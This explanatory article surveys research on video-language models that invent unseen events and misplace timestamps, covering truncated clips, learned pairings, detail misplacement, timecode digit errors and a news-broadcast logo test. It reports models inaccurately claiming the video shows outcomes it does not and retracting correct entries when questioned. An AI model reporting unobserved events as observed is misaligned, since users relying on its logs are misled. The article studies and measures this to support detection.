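Accuracy varied widely with the type of question. On MVBench, another video benchmark, accuracy with black screens was 86 per cent for questions about scene transitions but 28 per cent for questions about changes of state. Lee explains that questions about scene transitions name the event they ask about, whereas questions about changes of state require the model to observe something. The results for temporal reasoning are harder to interpret because the paper's text gives the benefit of real video as 0 to 9 points, but its table has larger values.

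These models did receive video frames and might have noted that they were black. The test also counts right answers and does not examine descriptions. It adds to the Stanford study by measuring performance on individual types of video question, and a model can do well on some types even when the video shows nothing.

### Answering as if the image were there

Developers often check whether a question needs its image by removing the image and telling the model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method, which they call guess mode, with mirage mode, in which they removed the image but left the prompt unchanged. In guess mode, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess and write down its reason.

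GPT-5.1 had the same knowledge in both conditions, but it scored lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks compared. On MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23 of the 30 subjects, guess mode did better in five, and they tied in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that when the model knows the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question, and when it proceeds as if the image were there, it also picks up on less obvious patterns in how the questions were written.

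The experiment doesn't fully support that interpretation. The comparison involved one model and no video benchmarks. Besides changing what the model was told about the image, the guess-mode prompt asked for a guess and a written reason, either of which could have affected the answers. There is stronger support for the practical conclusion that testers who tell a model its input is missing can underestimate what it will do when the input disappears without notice. They can find out what a model would write about a lost video by sending the usual prompt, word for word, without the video.

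### How training could produce mirages

Asadi and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Training gives the model an image, a question and the correct answer, and rewards it for predicting that answer. The reward is the same whether the model uses the image or predicts the answer from the question. A person would look at the image, but for a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, predicting the answer from the question alone may be easier.

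To test how well a model could answer without images, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new test questions, it beat every commercial model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Evidently, a set of questions can contain enough patterns for a model to answer them well without the images.

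Ahmed and colleagues put the argument into mathematical form. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. Training tries to minimise a loss, which is a measure of how poorly the model predicts the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

*H* is uncertainty about the answer, so the formula gives how much of it the image removes once the question is known. Suppose the question is what colour of block the child is holding, and the image always settles it. If the answer is red half the time and blue half the time, the image provides one bit. If it is red 99 per cent of the time, the image provides only about 0.08 bits, and training hardly penalises a model that answers "red" without looking.

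The second part of the argument concerns inputs that never occur in training. If every training example has a valid image, the loss does not depend on what the model does without one. In their proof, Ahmed and colleagues assume that a model without an image behaves as if it had received the most likely image for the question. This would explain the excess of disease in the medical mirages, because people tend to publish and ask about scans that show something abnormal. However, the proof does not show that real models behave this way.

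Models are probably more likely to ignore images in some subjects than in others. Across Ahmed and colleagues' ten sets of questions, at least one of five commercial models answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly without the image. But the image improved accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the set.

None of this identifies what happens inside the model, and Asadi and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as inferential. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests, from measurements of models' internal activity, that there may be two mechanisms: the model either answers directly from the text or forms an internal representation of a nonexistent image and answers from that. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and leaves the causal tests to later work.

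### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for making benchmarks depend on vision again. They run each model under comparison without the images, remove every question that any model answers correctly, and then run all the models with images on the remaining questions. They applied B-Clean to three still-image benchmarks and three models, and the table gives each model's accuracy before and after cleaning.

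| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

About three quarters of the questions were removed, even from MMMU-Pro, which had already been filtered to exclude questions that text-only models could answer. The second- and third-placed models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM.

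Lucky guesses account for part of the loss. If three models each guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, of the questions. With four options the figure is 58 per cent. B-Clean would remove those questions even though their text contained no clue to the answer.

On MicroVQA, the accuracies after cleaning are close to the 20 per cent that random choice among five options would give. But B-Clean has removed exactly the questions on which a model's expectations happened to be right, so a model that still relied on those expectations could do worse than chance on the rest. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned accuracies as absolute measures or comparing them with results from models not used in the cleaning. They also acknowledge that some questions answerable without images may remain.

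If Ben-Levi and colleagues are right about the two mechanisms, cleaning the questions deals only with answers that come from the text, and leaves a model just as prone to answering from an image it has made up. B-Clean also compares answers with an answer key, which doesn't exist for a log of a child's play session until someone watches the recording.

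## How models complete an event from its beginning

When a model processes the opening of a recording, it can predict from it what comes next. A diver who has left the board will almost certainly hit the water, and a child holding a block above a tower will probably put it on top. These predictions are reasonable, but the model errs when it reports them as something the video shows. Huang and colleagues call this error context-driven fabrication.

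### Clips that stop before the outcome

*MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 sports with predictable endings. Jumpers and gymnasts land, divers enter the water, and throwers release the javelin, discus, hammer or shot. The source datasets marked where each step of the action began, so the researchers could delete every frame from the start of the final step onward. A shortened high-jump clip may show the athlete run up, take off and clear the bar, but not land. The researchers took 32 frames from each clip and gave them to ten open-weight models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

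Each clip came with two opposite questions. For a dive, the questions were whether the video showed someone entering the water and whether it showed no one entering the water. The negative question is needed because many models tend to say yes to any question. If the clip stops with the diver in mid-air, the right answers are no to the first question and yes to the second. A model that always says yes gets one right, while a model that treats the dive as finished answers yes and then no, and gets both wrong.

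On the shortened clips, MiniCPM-V-4.5 answered yes to the positive question 99 per cent of the time and to the negative one 97 per cent of the time, so its answers mostly reflect a tendency to agree. InternVL3-8B also answered yes to the positive question 99 per cent of the time, but it answered no to the negative one 90 per cent of the time, so its answers consistently indicated that the athlete had completed the movement.

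The researchers also asked each model to describe the athlete's actions, without mentioning the outcome. The table gives the results for all ten models.

| Model | Pair accuracy | All four answers right | Descriptions that included the removed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsier2-7B | 29.1% | 9.3% | 5.7% |
| Perception-LM-8B | 22.3% | 7.4% | 53.7% |
| VideoLlama3-7B | 18.1% | 5.8% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.5% | 2.7% | 57.0% |
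| Molmo-2-8B | 11.1% | 0.1% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.0% | 0.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.1% | 0.0% | 66.8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 6.9% | 0.1% | 36.0% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.8% | 0.0% | 54.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5.5% | 0.3% | 66.2% |

Chen and colleagues describe pair accuracy as the share of cases in which a model answers both questions correctly, but their detailed figures do not fit that description. Tarsier2 has a reported pair accuracy of 29.1 per cent, yet it answered the negative question correctly on only 12.4 per cent of the shortened clips, so it cannot have answered both questions correctly on more than that. The figures do fit a calculation that counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for both the full clip and the shortened one, then averages the results for the two questions. Random answers would score 25 per cent by that measure, and only Tarsier2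 did better. Random answers would get all four right (two questions on two clips) about 6 per cent of the time.

The same figures give the share of shortened clips on which a model answers both questions correctly. This share is (*p* + *n* − *d*)/2, where *p* is the share of clips on which it answers the positive question correctly, *n* the share on which it answers the negative question correctly, and *d* the share on which it answers exactly one of the two correctly. The result is about 10 per cent for Tarsier2 and 17 per cent for Perception-LM, the highest of the ten models.

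Tarsier2 did far better than the other models at describing the clips. But when a question named the outcome, 52 per cent of its answers wrongly confirmed that the outcome was in the shortened clip. So someone who asks when the tower falls may get a made-up answer from a model that would not have mentioned a fall unprompted.

The description rates are approximate. Any description containing a word for the removed action counted as a fabrication, so a careful sentence such as "the clip ends before the diver enters the water" could be counted wrongly. The researchers used a second language model to classify whether the other descriptions implied the outcome, and counted doubtful cases as no. They also reviewed the results by hand.

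### How much of a dive is enough

Chen and colleagues cut videos of dives at different points and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same two questions about each clip to find out when the expectation begins. None of the clips showed the diver entering the water.

| Share of the dive shown | Positive question answered correctly | Negative question answered correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.7% | 80.1% | 80.4% |
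| 20% | 45.0% | 63.3% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 41.4% | 27.6% |
| 40% | 3.1% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The model got worse as it received more of the dive, which suggests that its errors did not come from seeing too little. The extra frames made the entry into the water more predictable, and the model reported the entry as if it were visible. At the halfway point of the dive, it answered yes to the positive question on 99.9 per cent of the clips.

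Accuracy had already collapsed by the halfway point, when the diver was still in the air, so ambiguity could explain only the errors on the clips cut latest, where the diver may have been close enough to the water for a yes to be defensible. The model might also have read the question loosely, as asking whether this was a dive, but its descriptions count against that. Across the 11 sports, 57 per cent of Qwen3-VL's descriptions included the missing outcome when nobody had asked about it.

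The series covers one sport and one small model, so the percentages will not carry over to other cases. It does suggest that a model is more likely to invent what happens next when a video stops mid-action, such as while a child is lowering a block onto a tower, than when it stops while the child is sitting still.

### Learned pairings

Objects, settings and routines can also create expectations without any movement in progress. Chen and colleagues measured these in Charades, a collection of home videos. For an object *o* and an action *v*, they calculated

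*P*(*v* | *o*) = *N*(*o*, *v*) ÷ the total number of recorded actions with *o*

where *N*(*o*, *v*) is the number of times the action occurs with the object. Sitting made up 97 per cent of the recorded actions with a chair, and opening made up 56 per cent of those with a refrigerator. The researchers then asked Qwen3-VL-8B about actions that usually go with an object in the clip but did not happen there.

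The model wrongly accepted an absent action 43 per cent of the time when that action accounted for less than 28 per cent of what people did with the object, and 77 per cent of the time when it accounted for more than 74 per cent. The published percentages are consistent with only 48 clips in each group, so the exact rates are uncertain. But errors also became more common as scenes were more strongly linked to actions, and as one action more reliably came before or after another.

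An action can be highly probable given an object either because it is specific to that object or because it is common with all objects. To separate these cases, Chen and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, log(*P*(*v* | *o*)/*P*(*v*)), which is high when the action is much more common with this object than in general. Among the high-probability pairs, Qwen3-VL correctly rejected the absent action 67 per cent of the time when this value was high, but only 22 per cent of the time when it was medium and 30 per cent when it was low. They suggest that distinctive actions need stronger visual confirmation, while picking something up or putting it down fits almost any scene. These two actions also make up most of a log of a child playing with blocks.

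Another part of MoHallBench tested models on truncated clips of household activities. The researchers cut clips from Charades to remove the action expected before or after the one shown. For example, people in these clips who took out a phone usually put it away next. Averaged over the two questions, the ten models correctly rejected the missing action between 21 and 42 per cent of the time. The problem therefore extends from sports, where gravity guarantees the ending, to activities where the missing action is only likely.

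Using more frames did not solve the problem either. In the object tests, going from 2 to 128 frames raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on actions that happened from 32 to 76 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on actions that did not happen from 74 to 44 per cent.

### Larger models and missing steps

All the models in MoHallBench are small. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tested some larger ones, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They removed a meaningful step from each video and presented the rest as complete. Asked to choose the correct sequence of actions from four options, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 70 per cent of the time, Qwen3-VL-235B 46 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 32 per cent. People scored 82 per cent on a set of 100 such videos.

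Gemini's score fell to 38 per cent when it had to write a summary, compared with 78 per cent for people. Model size evidently helps, but even a strong model has trouble leaving out the expected step when it writes freely. The automated judge penalised any content absent from a reference summary of the visible footage, so some of Gemini's failures may have had nothing to do with the missing step.

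Models also often fail to notice edits to a video. Sethuraman and colleagues inserted faults into home videos and asked models to find them. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91 per cent of the spatial faults, such as added objects and colour shifts, but only 31 per cent of the temporal ones, which included shuffled frames and cuts of several seconds. Models frequently described videos with temporal faults as one continuous action.

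A model's expectations can override even footage that it did receive. When given a reversed video in which a burning candle grows back, one model described the candle melting as usual. Researchers found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's video encoder, which processes the frames, still carried this kind of overridden visual information in its output, but that detection fell to chance in the late layers of the language model. In principle, correcting those layers could recover the evidence. This would not work for a truncated recording, because the missing minutes never reached the encoder.

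### Following the story

A whole video can also create expectations if its scenes seem to tell one story. *NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) made 9,000 edited videos, averaging 199 seconds, from 1,000 originals by inserting a clip from a different video at the start, middle or end. The inserted clips ranged from very similar to the original to quite unlike it. A model that favours a coherent story over the footage may leave out the inserted clip or invent something to connect it to the rest.

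In examples from advertisements, one model invented a transition between scenes at a resort and left out a noise-meter test that interrupted a vacuum cleaner advertisement. Across the edited videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash omitted 19 per cent of the inserted events, GPT-4o omitted 40 per cent, and models with public weights omitted between 33 and 86 per cent. Gemini described at least one false event in 44 per cent of its captions, and GPT-4o did so in 49 per cent.

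These totals include ordinary mistakes, so Lee and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on three older models. Each model received eight frames from an original video, first alone and then with one frame from the inserted clip. Without the extra frame, 25 to 48 per cent of the events the models described were false. Adding it raised that share by 2 to 4 percentage points, so the insertion explains only a small part of the false content.

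The comparison is weaker evidence that models suppress the inserted clip. The models omitted the clip's events more often when it was part of the edited video than when it was shown alone. But they received eight frames of the clip when it was shown alone and only one when it was in the edited video. This could explain the difference even if the models don't prefer a coherent story.

More frames reduced false content in these captions. For mPLUG-Owl3, the share of false events fell from 37 per cent with 8 frames to 22 per cent with 64. This is compatible with the opposite trend in MoHallBench. Extra frames give a captioning model more real events to describe, but when a question names a plausible action that is absent from the video, they can also make a model more likely to say it happened.

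### Rare events

Unusual events test whether a model reports the footage or the most common version of a scene. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) collected 400 mostly short videos for *EventHallusion*, many of which show something uncommon but possible. In one, people stand in the traffic lane while a car is on the pedestrian crossing. GPT-4o answered 92 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 48 per cent of its free descriptions matched the event in the video. People answered almost every question correctly. Not every failed description is a fabrication, since one that left out the unusual event would also fail.

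In October 2026, Cai, Yuan and colleagues reported in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* that an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49 per cent on the two kinds of task combined. With the same weighting, GPT-4o's results from 2024 come to about 73 per cent, though the two papers may have set up their tests differently. GPT-4o is now an old model, and neither paper tests the latest commercial models.

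These results suggest that a model could have logged the toy horse at 9:35 in the invented play session even if it had frames showing the child lying under the table with a torch.

### From a few seconds to an hour

The clips in MoHallBench last 8.29 seconds on average. Each sports clip omits one outcome that would follow almost immediately, and the researchers chose the sports because that outcome is so predictable. By contrast, the opening 110 seconds of a play session don't make any particular event inevitable 15 minutes later. It is therefore an inference that the same tendency leads models to invent the unseen remainder of an hour-long recording. There appears to be no published controlled test in which researchers cut a recording of that length partway through and counted what models added about the rest.

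Some of the closest evidence comes from streaming video, where a model receives footage as it arrives and has to decide when to answer. *PACE* (2026) cites a finding that 92.7 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's incorrect responses on one streaming benchmark came before the relevant event had finished. In an example from *PhoStream* (2026), models were told to wait until a challenge ended and the winner was announced, but some answered earlier.

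An early answer can be wrong without being invented. In an example from *PACE*, a model is asked how many seasonings a recipe uses and answers "two" before the third appears, which is correct for the footage so far. The streaming tests also measure when a model answers a single question, which is a different task from writing a full account of footage it never receives.

A model may invent a long log one entry at a time. A language model bases each new word on its input and everything it has already written, so a fabricated entry influences the next one. If the footage ends as the child starts to rebuild the tower, the model may write that the child finishes it at 2:10. A finished tower makes a fall likely, so in the next entry the child knocks it down at 2:25, and in the one after that the child gathers up the blocks. MoHallBench cannot measure how long such a chain would get, because it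 scores only the first missing outcome.

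## How timestamps go wrong

A model writes the timestamps in an invented log as text, token by token, just as it writes the events. It can use the order of the frames and any times supplied with them, but it has no clock that runs while the video plays. If the frames come without times, it has to estimate them.

### How models represent time

Most language models attach a position encoding to each token, a set of numbers that marks its place in the sequence. This preserves the order of the frames, but *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) points out that frame numbers don't give absolute time, and that the same footage gets different numbers at different sampling rates. At one frame per second, the 17th frame of the play session comes from 0:16. If 32 frames are spread evenly over the whole 20 minutes, the 17th comes from 10:00.

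Alibaba has tried two solutions in its Qwen models. Qwen2.5-VL tied its position encodings to actual time. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), this approach had two drawbacks. It gave long videos very large and widely spaced position numbers, which made the videos harder for the model to understand, and it required costly training on video at many frame rates. Qwen3-VL instead receives a text label, such as "3.0 seconds", before each small chunk of video. Alibaba trained it on labels in two formats, one in seconds and the other in hours, minutes and seconds, so that it would learn both.

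According to Google's documentation, quoted in the April 2025 blog post *How does Gemini process videos?*, the Gemini service adds timestamps every second. Users refer to a moment in minutes and seconds. The quoted passage does not explain what form the timestamps take inside the model.

*TimeLens* (2025) compared ways of supplying times to a model that has to locate events in a video. Position encodings gave unsatisfactory results. Other methods drew the time onto each frame or listed all the times in the prompt. The best method placed text labels between the frames, giving actual times rather than frame numbers.

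Text labels also help when software compresses a video by discarding some of its tokens. *VidToC* (2026) describes two ways to handle the position numbers of the remaining tokens, either keeping the old numbers and leaving gaps or renumbering. If half the tokens are discarded and the rest are renumbered, a frame from late in the recording can get a number that used to belong to the middle, but its text label still gives the original time.

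### Misplaced, invented and impossible times

The tower's fall in the invented log really happened, so changing its time from 1:10 to 1:41 would correct the entry. A new time wouldn't correct the entry at 9:35, because the child never fed a toy horse. A log can also include times past the end of the video, such as 21:15 in a 20-minute recording. Anyone who knows the video's length can spot that error, but they would have to watch the footage to find out whether the entry describes a real, earlier event.

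A model can find the right moment in a video and still write the wrong time for it. *Temporal Weight Surgery* (Asgarov and Thomas, 2026) traced how this happens in two models with public weights. Each model was given 448 evenly spaced frames from a video and asked when a particular event took place. For an event at 12:40, Qwen3-VL-8B may begin its answer with "12". The next token can be a colon, which leads to a time in minutes and seconds, or a decimal point, which turns the answer into about 12 seconds. The model makes this choice in its last few layers, and often gets it wrong.

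For an event that ran from 15:34 to 15:40, the model answered "15.0 - 18.0 seconds". When the researchers forced a colon after the 15 and let the model write the rest, it gave 15:35 to 15:40. They did the same for 294 answers where the model had been reasonably likely to write a colon. In 131 of these (45 per cent), the number before the decimal point was already the correct minute, compared with 16 per cent expected by chance. This suggests that the model sometimes has more accurate information about the time than its answer shows. The evidence is weaker than the 45 per cent figure implies, because 95 of the 131 events began in the first minute of the video.

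The other model, TimeLens-8B, is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B with extra training in locating events. It tends to drop a digit from its timestamps. For an event at 1,744 to 1,795 seconds, it answered 174 to 179 seconds, which moves the event from the 30th minute to the third. When the researchers made it write another digit, that digit was right in only 6 of 428 start times. The model apparently had information about the number's rough size but not its exact value.

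Users can't easily fix either error. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B for times in seconds made its answers worse, and so did asking for minutes and seconds. Converting every suspiciously early answer would make correct early answers wrong.

Slips in writing accounted for only a minority of the remaining mistakes. Between 40 and 47 per cent of the answers on the test videos missed the event entirely. On a separate set of practice videos, when the event came in the final third, Qwen3-VL-8B placed it too early by an average of 39 per cent of the video's length, which would be more than 23 minutes in an hour-long recording.

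### Details moved from one part of a video to another

A model can also place something it saw in one part of a video in another part. *ELV-Halluc* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 200 YouTube videos averaging just over 11 minutes. Each video contains two to ten separate events of the same kind, such as the items in a news programme or the goals in a football match. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted a timed caption for each event, people corrected the captions, and GPT-4o then produced versions with one detail changed.

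One caption covers 1:57 to 6:51 of a news programme, in which the presenter reports on measles in front of a picture of a vaccine box. In one altered caption, the picture shows the flags of the United States and Ukraine, a detail taken from elsewhere in the programme. In another, it shows a Covid-19 test, which appears nowhere in the programme. The model judges whether each caption is totally correct and gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the true caption and rejects the altered one, so random answers would get credit for 25 per cent of pairs.

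A model that rejects the Covid-19 test but accepts the flags has probably registered the flags and assigned them to the wrong item. Lu and colleagues call this semantic aggregation hallucination, and estimate how much it contributes to a model's errors with

SAH ratio = (*Out* − *In*) ÷ (1 − *In*)

where *In* is accuracy on pairs whose false detail comes from elsewhere in the same video, and *Out* is accuracy on pairs whose false detail comes from outside it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *In* averages 14.4 per cent and *Out* 22.0 per cent. The gap of 7.6 points, divided by the 85.6 per cent of in-video pairs that the model got wrong, gives about 9 per cent. The table shows six of the 16 models, with accuracies averaged over the four kinds of detail in the test.

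| Model | *In* | *Out* | SAH ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4% | 22.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.0% | 34.1% | 5.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 27.4% | 31.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 55.5% | 9.8% |

Gemini's results are not comparable with the others because it drafted the captions. A low ratio does not necessarily mean a model did well. GPT-4o has one of the lowest, but its accuracy is far below chance, which happens when a model tends to give the same answer to both captions in a pair. GPT-4o also had a harder task than some of the other models. According to the supplement to *ELV-Halluc*, it received 50 frames and was told only their number and the video's length, so it had to work out the time of each frame.

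The 0.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-32B comes from opposite results cancelling out. When the false detail came from the same video, the model did 8 points worse on visual details, such as colours and on-screen text, but 8 points better on general statements, such as which team was winning. For visual details alone, its ratio would be almost 10 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's about 18 per cent. Details that change quickly seem to be the easiest to misplace, so a log of which block a child is holding may be especially prone to this error.

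For most of the models that Lu and colleagues tested at different frame counts, more frames improved overall accuracy but also raised the SAH ratio. They attribute this to extra frames leaving less of the video to guess at while giving the model more real details to mix up. Accuracy and the ratio can rise together because the ratio measures misplacement as a share of errors. Suppose extra frames raise *In* from 10 to 20 per cent and *Out* from 15 to 30 per cent. The model makes fewer errors on both measures, but its ratio rises from about 6 per cent to 12.5 per cent. The ratio also rose with the number of events in a video, but not consistently with its length.

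Giving a model more frames does not always improve its overall accuracy. In one set of results from Gong and colleagues, going from 16 to 64 frames raised VideoMind's score on a hallucination test from 75 to 79 per cent but lowered Video-R1's from 81 to 64 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that the SAH ratio measures a problem with time and not just poor vision. In the supplement, models that were better at locating events in short clips tended to have lower ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The ratio's correlations with two tests of general video understanding were below 0.2. Attention, the weight that a model gives to each frame, was also measured in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When a caption contained a detail from elsewhere in the video, the centre of the model's attention drifted away from the correct part, mostly in the later layers. *EVA* (2026) reports a ratio of 5 per cent for a newer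 system that chooses which parts of a video to inspect, so the error can be reduced.

*ELV-Halluc* is limited as evidence about logs because it tests how models judge captions covering anything from 20 seconds to several minutes, and the models never have to write a time. It can show that a model would accept a caption describing the wrong picture behind a newsreader, but not how often a model would write 1:10 for a tower that fell at 1:41.

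### A timed table of logos

The GDELT Project, which analyses world news coverage, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a 30-minute American news broadcast from 2023 and asked for a table of every logo, with timecodes. The video took 554,741 tokens, which is about 31 minutes at roughly 300 tokens per second of video. The whole broadcast therefore seems to have reached the model, so truncation is an unlikely cause of what followed.

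Gemini's first table left out a box of Lipton soup that is visible in the background at 9:52. When asked for even the briefest appearance of any brand, Gemini added the soup, but it also added a JPMorgan Chase logo at 14:27 and 14:31. At those times, the video shows President Biden standing at a podium in front of a screen with the words "JOBS FOR AMERICANS". Gemini invented the logo but described the rest of the scene correctly.

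GDELT got the same two JPMorgan entries after switching to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and a different image resolution. But Gemini 2.5 Pro may have copied the logo from the earlier answer rather than confirmed it independently. GDELT had apparently continued the same conversation, and the new table repeats almost every row of the old one before adding others.

Asking the model about its own entries was no more reliable. When GDELT asked where the logo was, Gemini retracted the entry. It also retracted a BMW listed at 9:33 when GDELT asked about it, although a person who checked the footage found the car there. When asked to recheck its whole table of brands, Gemini retracted an entry for a local television station's logo, which was not in the table.

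GDELT then started a new session and asked again for a table of vehicles. This time Gemini placed the BMW at 2:34, in the middle of a story about a spy balloon. GDELT concluded that Gemini was making up the timecodes completely. But many of the timecodes had the same seconds in both tables and different minutes, which suggests a more specific error.

| Vehicle | Time in the first session | Time in the new session |
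|---|---|---|
| Black BMW | 9:33 | 2:34 |
| Wrecked Nissan Rogue | 9:40 | 2:39 |
| United Airlines Boeing 757 | 13:05 | 3:05 |
| Jeep Wrangler | 20:47 | 20:47 |
| Silver Chevrolet Cruze | 21:10 | 21:10 |

Gemini more likely located the vehicles and then wrote the wrong minutes, since invented times would be unlikely to agree so closely on the seconds. The change from 13:05 to 3:05 resembles the digit that TimeLens-8B drops, but dropping a digit cannot turn 9:33 into 2:34. This informal test used a single broadcast and two Gemini models that are now old, so it illustrates the kinds of error but doesn't show how common they are.

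Some entries combine several errors. In the first session, Gemini got the time, the cars and the action wrong when it described a family at 29:08 loading a baby into a black sedan beside a red Toyota RAV4. GDELT found a couple with a baby about a minute earlier, facing away from the kerb, beside a blue sedan and a red SUV that was not a RAV4.

### Visible clocks

Users have reported similar trouble with timecodes, though nobody has confirmed their accounts. *Gemini 2.0 Flash Video Undestanding Issues* describes timecodes that were right for a few minutes and then made up. The user tried giving the model the correct times of some scenes, hoping to steer the rest. The user also tried ordinary chat and two ways of forcing the answer into a fixed format, and noticed no significant difference.

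In another thread, *[Gemini 2.5 Pro] Severe Timestamp/Timecode Jumping Issues in Video Transcription*, a user reports timestamps that jumped erratically and sometimes ran past the end of the video. Keeping videos under 25 minutes did not help, nor did adding a running timecode to the picture and telling the model to read it.

A visible clock should help because it puts the correct time in every frame, but the model has to read the digits, which can be lost when frames are shrunk, and use them instead of the timestamps the service supplies. The same user split long recordings into pieces and found the times especially poor in pieces that did not start at zero. If a piece begins at 25:00 in the original, the clock may show 28:10 in a frame that the service timestamps 3:10, and the model can write either. It is safer to have the model give times from the start of the piece and let a program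 add the 25 minutes.

A clock may also mislead a model that does read it. In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) placed false text on videos and found that models often followed the text instead of the picture. In one example, the text gave the wrong count for an event, and a model reported that it happened twice although the footage showed it more times. The false captions were not clocks, so it is an inference that a camera set to the wrong hour would put the wrong hours in a model's log. The camera's clock is easy to check before recording.

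### Scoring a predicted time

Researchers usually score predicted times with temporal intersection over union, or temporal IoU. This is the time that the true and predicted intervals share, divided by the time that at least one of them covers, so a perfect answer scores 1. Suppose a child hides under the table from 12:10 to 12:25, and the model puts this at 12:20 to 12:40. The intervals share 5 seconds (12:20 to 12:25) and together cover 30 seconds (12:10 to 12:40), so the score is 5/30, or about 0.17.

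The same timing error lowers the score more for a short event than for a long one. If the predicted interval has the right length *d* but starts *s* seconds late, with *s* less than *d*, the score is (*d* − *s*)/(*d* + *s*). A 5-second delay gives a score of 0.85 for a 60-second event, 0.5 for a 15-second event and 0 for a 5-second event.

It also treats all complete misses alike. An answer of 12:26 to 12:41 would score 0, as would 3:00 to 3:15 or an interval past the end of the recording. *TimeLens2* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness in training, because a model that gets 0 for both a near miss and a distant one cannot learn which was better. The paper adds a second reward based on how far the predicted interval would have to move to match the true one.

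The table gives some of their results as average temporal IoU on a scale of 0 to 100. QVHighlights consists of short videos, while the two VUE-TR sets include much longer ones, some over an hour.

| Model | QVHighlights | VUE-TR | VUE-TR-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56.8 | – | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4 | 21.9 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 25.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 65.8 | 42.2 | 34.5 |
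| TimeLens2-8B | 70.2 | 53.5 | 47.7 |

Every model with a score in both columns did much worse on the longer videos. The sets differ in subject and question wording, so length may not explain the whole drop. But Asgarov and Thomas found a similar pattern within a single test. TimeLens-8B averaged 29.5 over all their questions and only 6.8 on videos of 30 minutes or more. It located almost nothing in the last fifth of those longer videos.

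TimeLens2-8B, a small model with special training, beat far larger general models, so much of the weakness seems to come from how models are trained. It still averaged less than half of a perfect score on VUE-TR-V2. In one 93.7-minute video, it found a brief event about 79 minutes in, while the comparison models drifted, missed the event or produced an invalid timestamp.

Gemini 3 Pro is the most recent Gemini model in this comparison, but Google has released newer models since. Google's agentic mode might do better. According to PPC Land, Google says the mode can be used to find split-second moments, but that is the seller's description of its purpose, not a measured score on a test like these.

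### Chance, even spacing and round numbers

A score means little unless it is compared with the score from random guessing. If an event lasts *d* seconds in a video of *L* seconds, a random moment falls within it with probability *d*/*L*. For a 15-second event in the 20-minute play session, that is about 1 per cent, but it can be far higher in a short clip.

*Temporal Insight Enhancement* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared an early model, Video-LLaMA, with random guessing on clips of household activity. The model's times were right in just under 30 per cent of cases, compared with 25.6 per cent for random times, so its score is weak evidence that it could locate events. The marking was also generous to the model, since an answer such as "at the beginning" counted as the whole first third of the clip, and "throughout the video" counted as all of it. Video-LLaMA is long out of date,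 but tests of newer models still need a random baseline.

A log with many timestamps can match many real events by luck. Suppose a fabricated log has a child picking up a block every 30 seconds, and a checker accepts any entry within 5 seconds of the real event. The accepted windows cover 10 of every 30 seconds, so a real pick-up at a random moment has a one in three chance of matching an entry. To estimate how many matches luck would produce for a given log, the checker can shift all its times by the same random amount, count the matches, and repeat this with several different shifts. If the original times match no better than the shifted ones, they carry little information about when things happened.

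Evenly spaced entries are a reason to look more closely, because a model without evidence can easily continue a pattern of one event every 30 seconds. Too many round numbers are another reason. About a fifth of real times, rounded to the second, end in 0 or 5, so a log of 40 events should have around eight. If 30 of the 40 do, something other than the child's behaviour is probably shaping the times.

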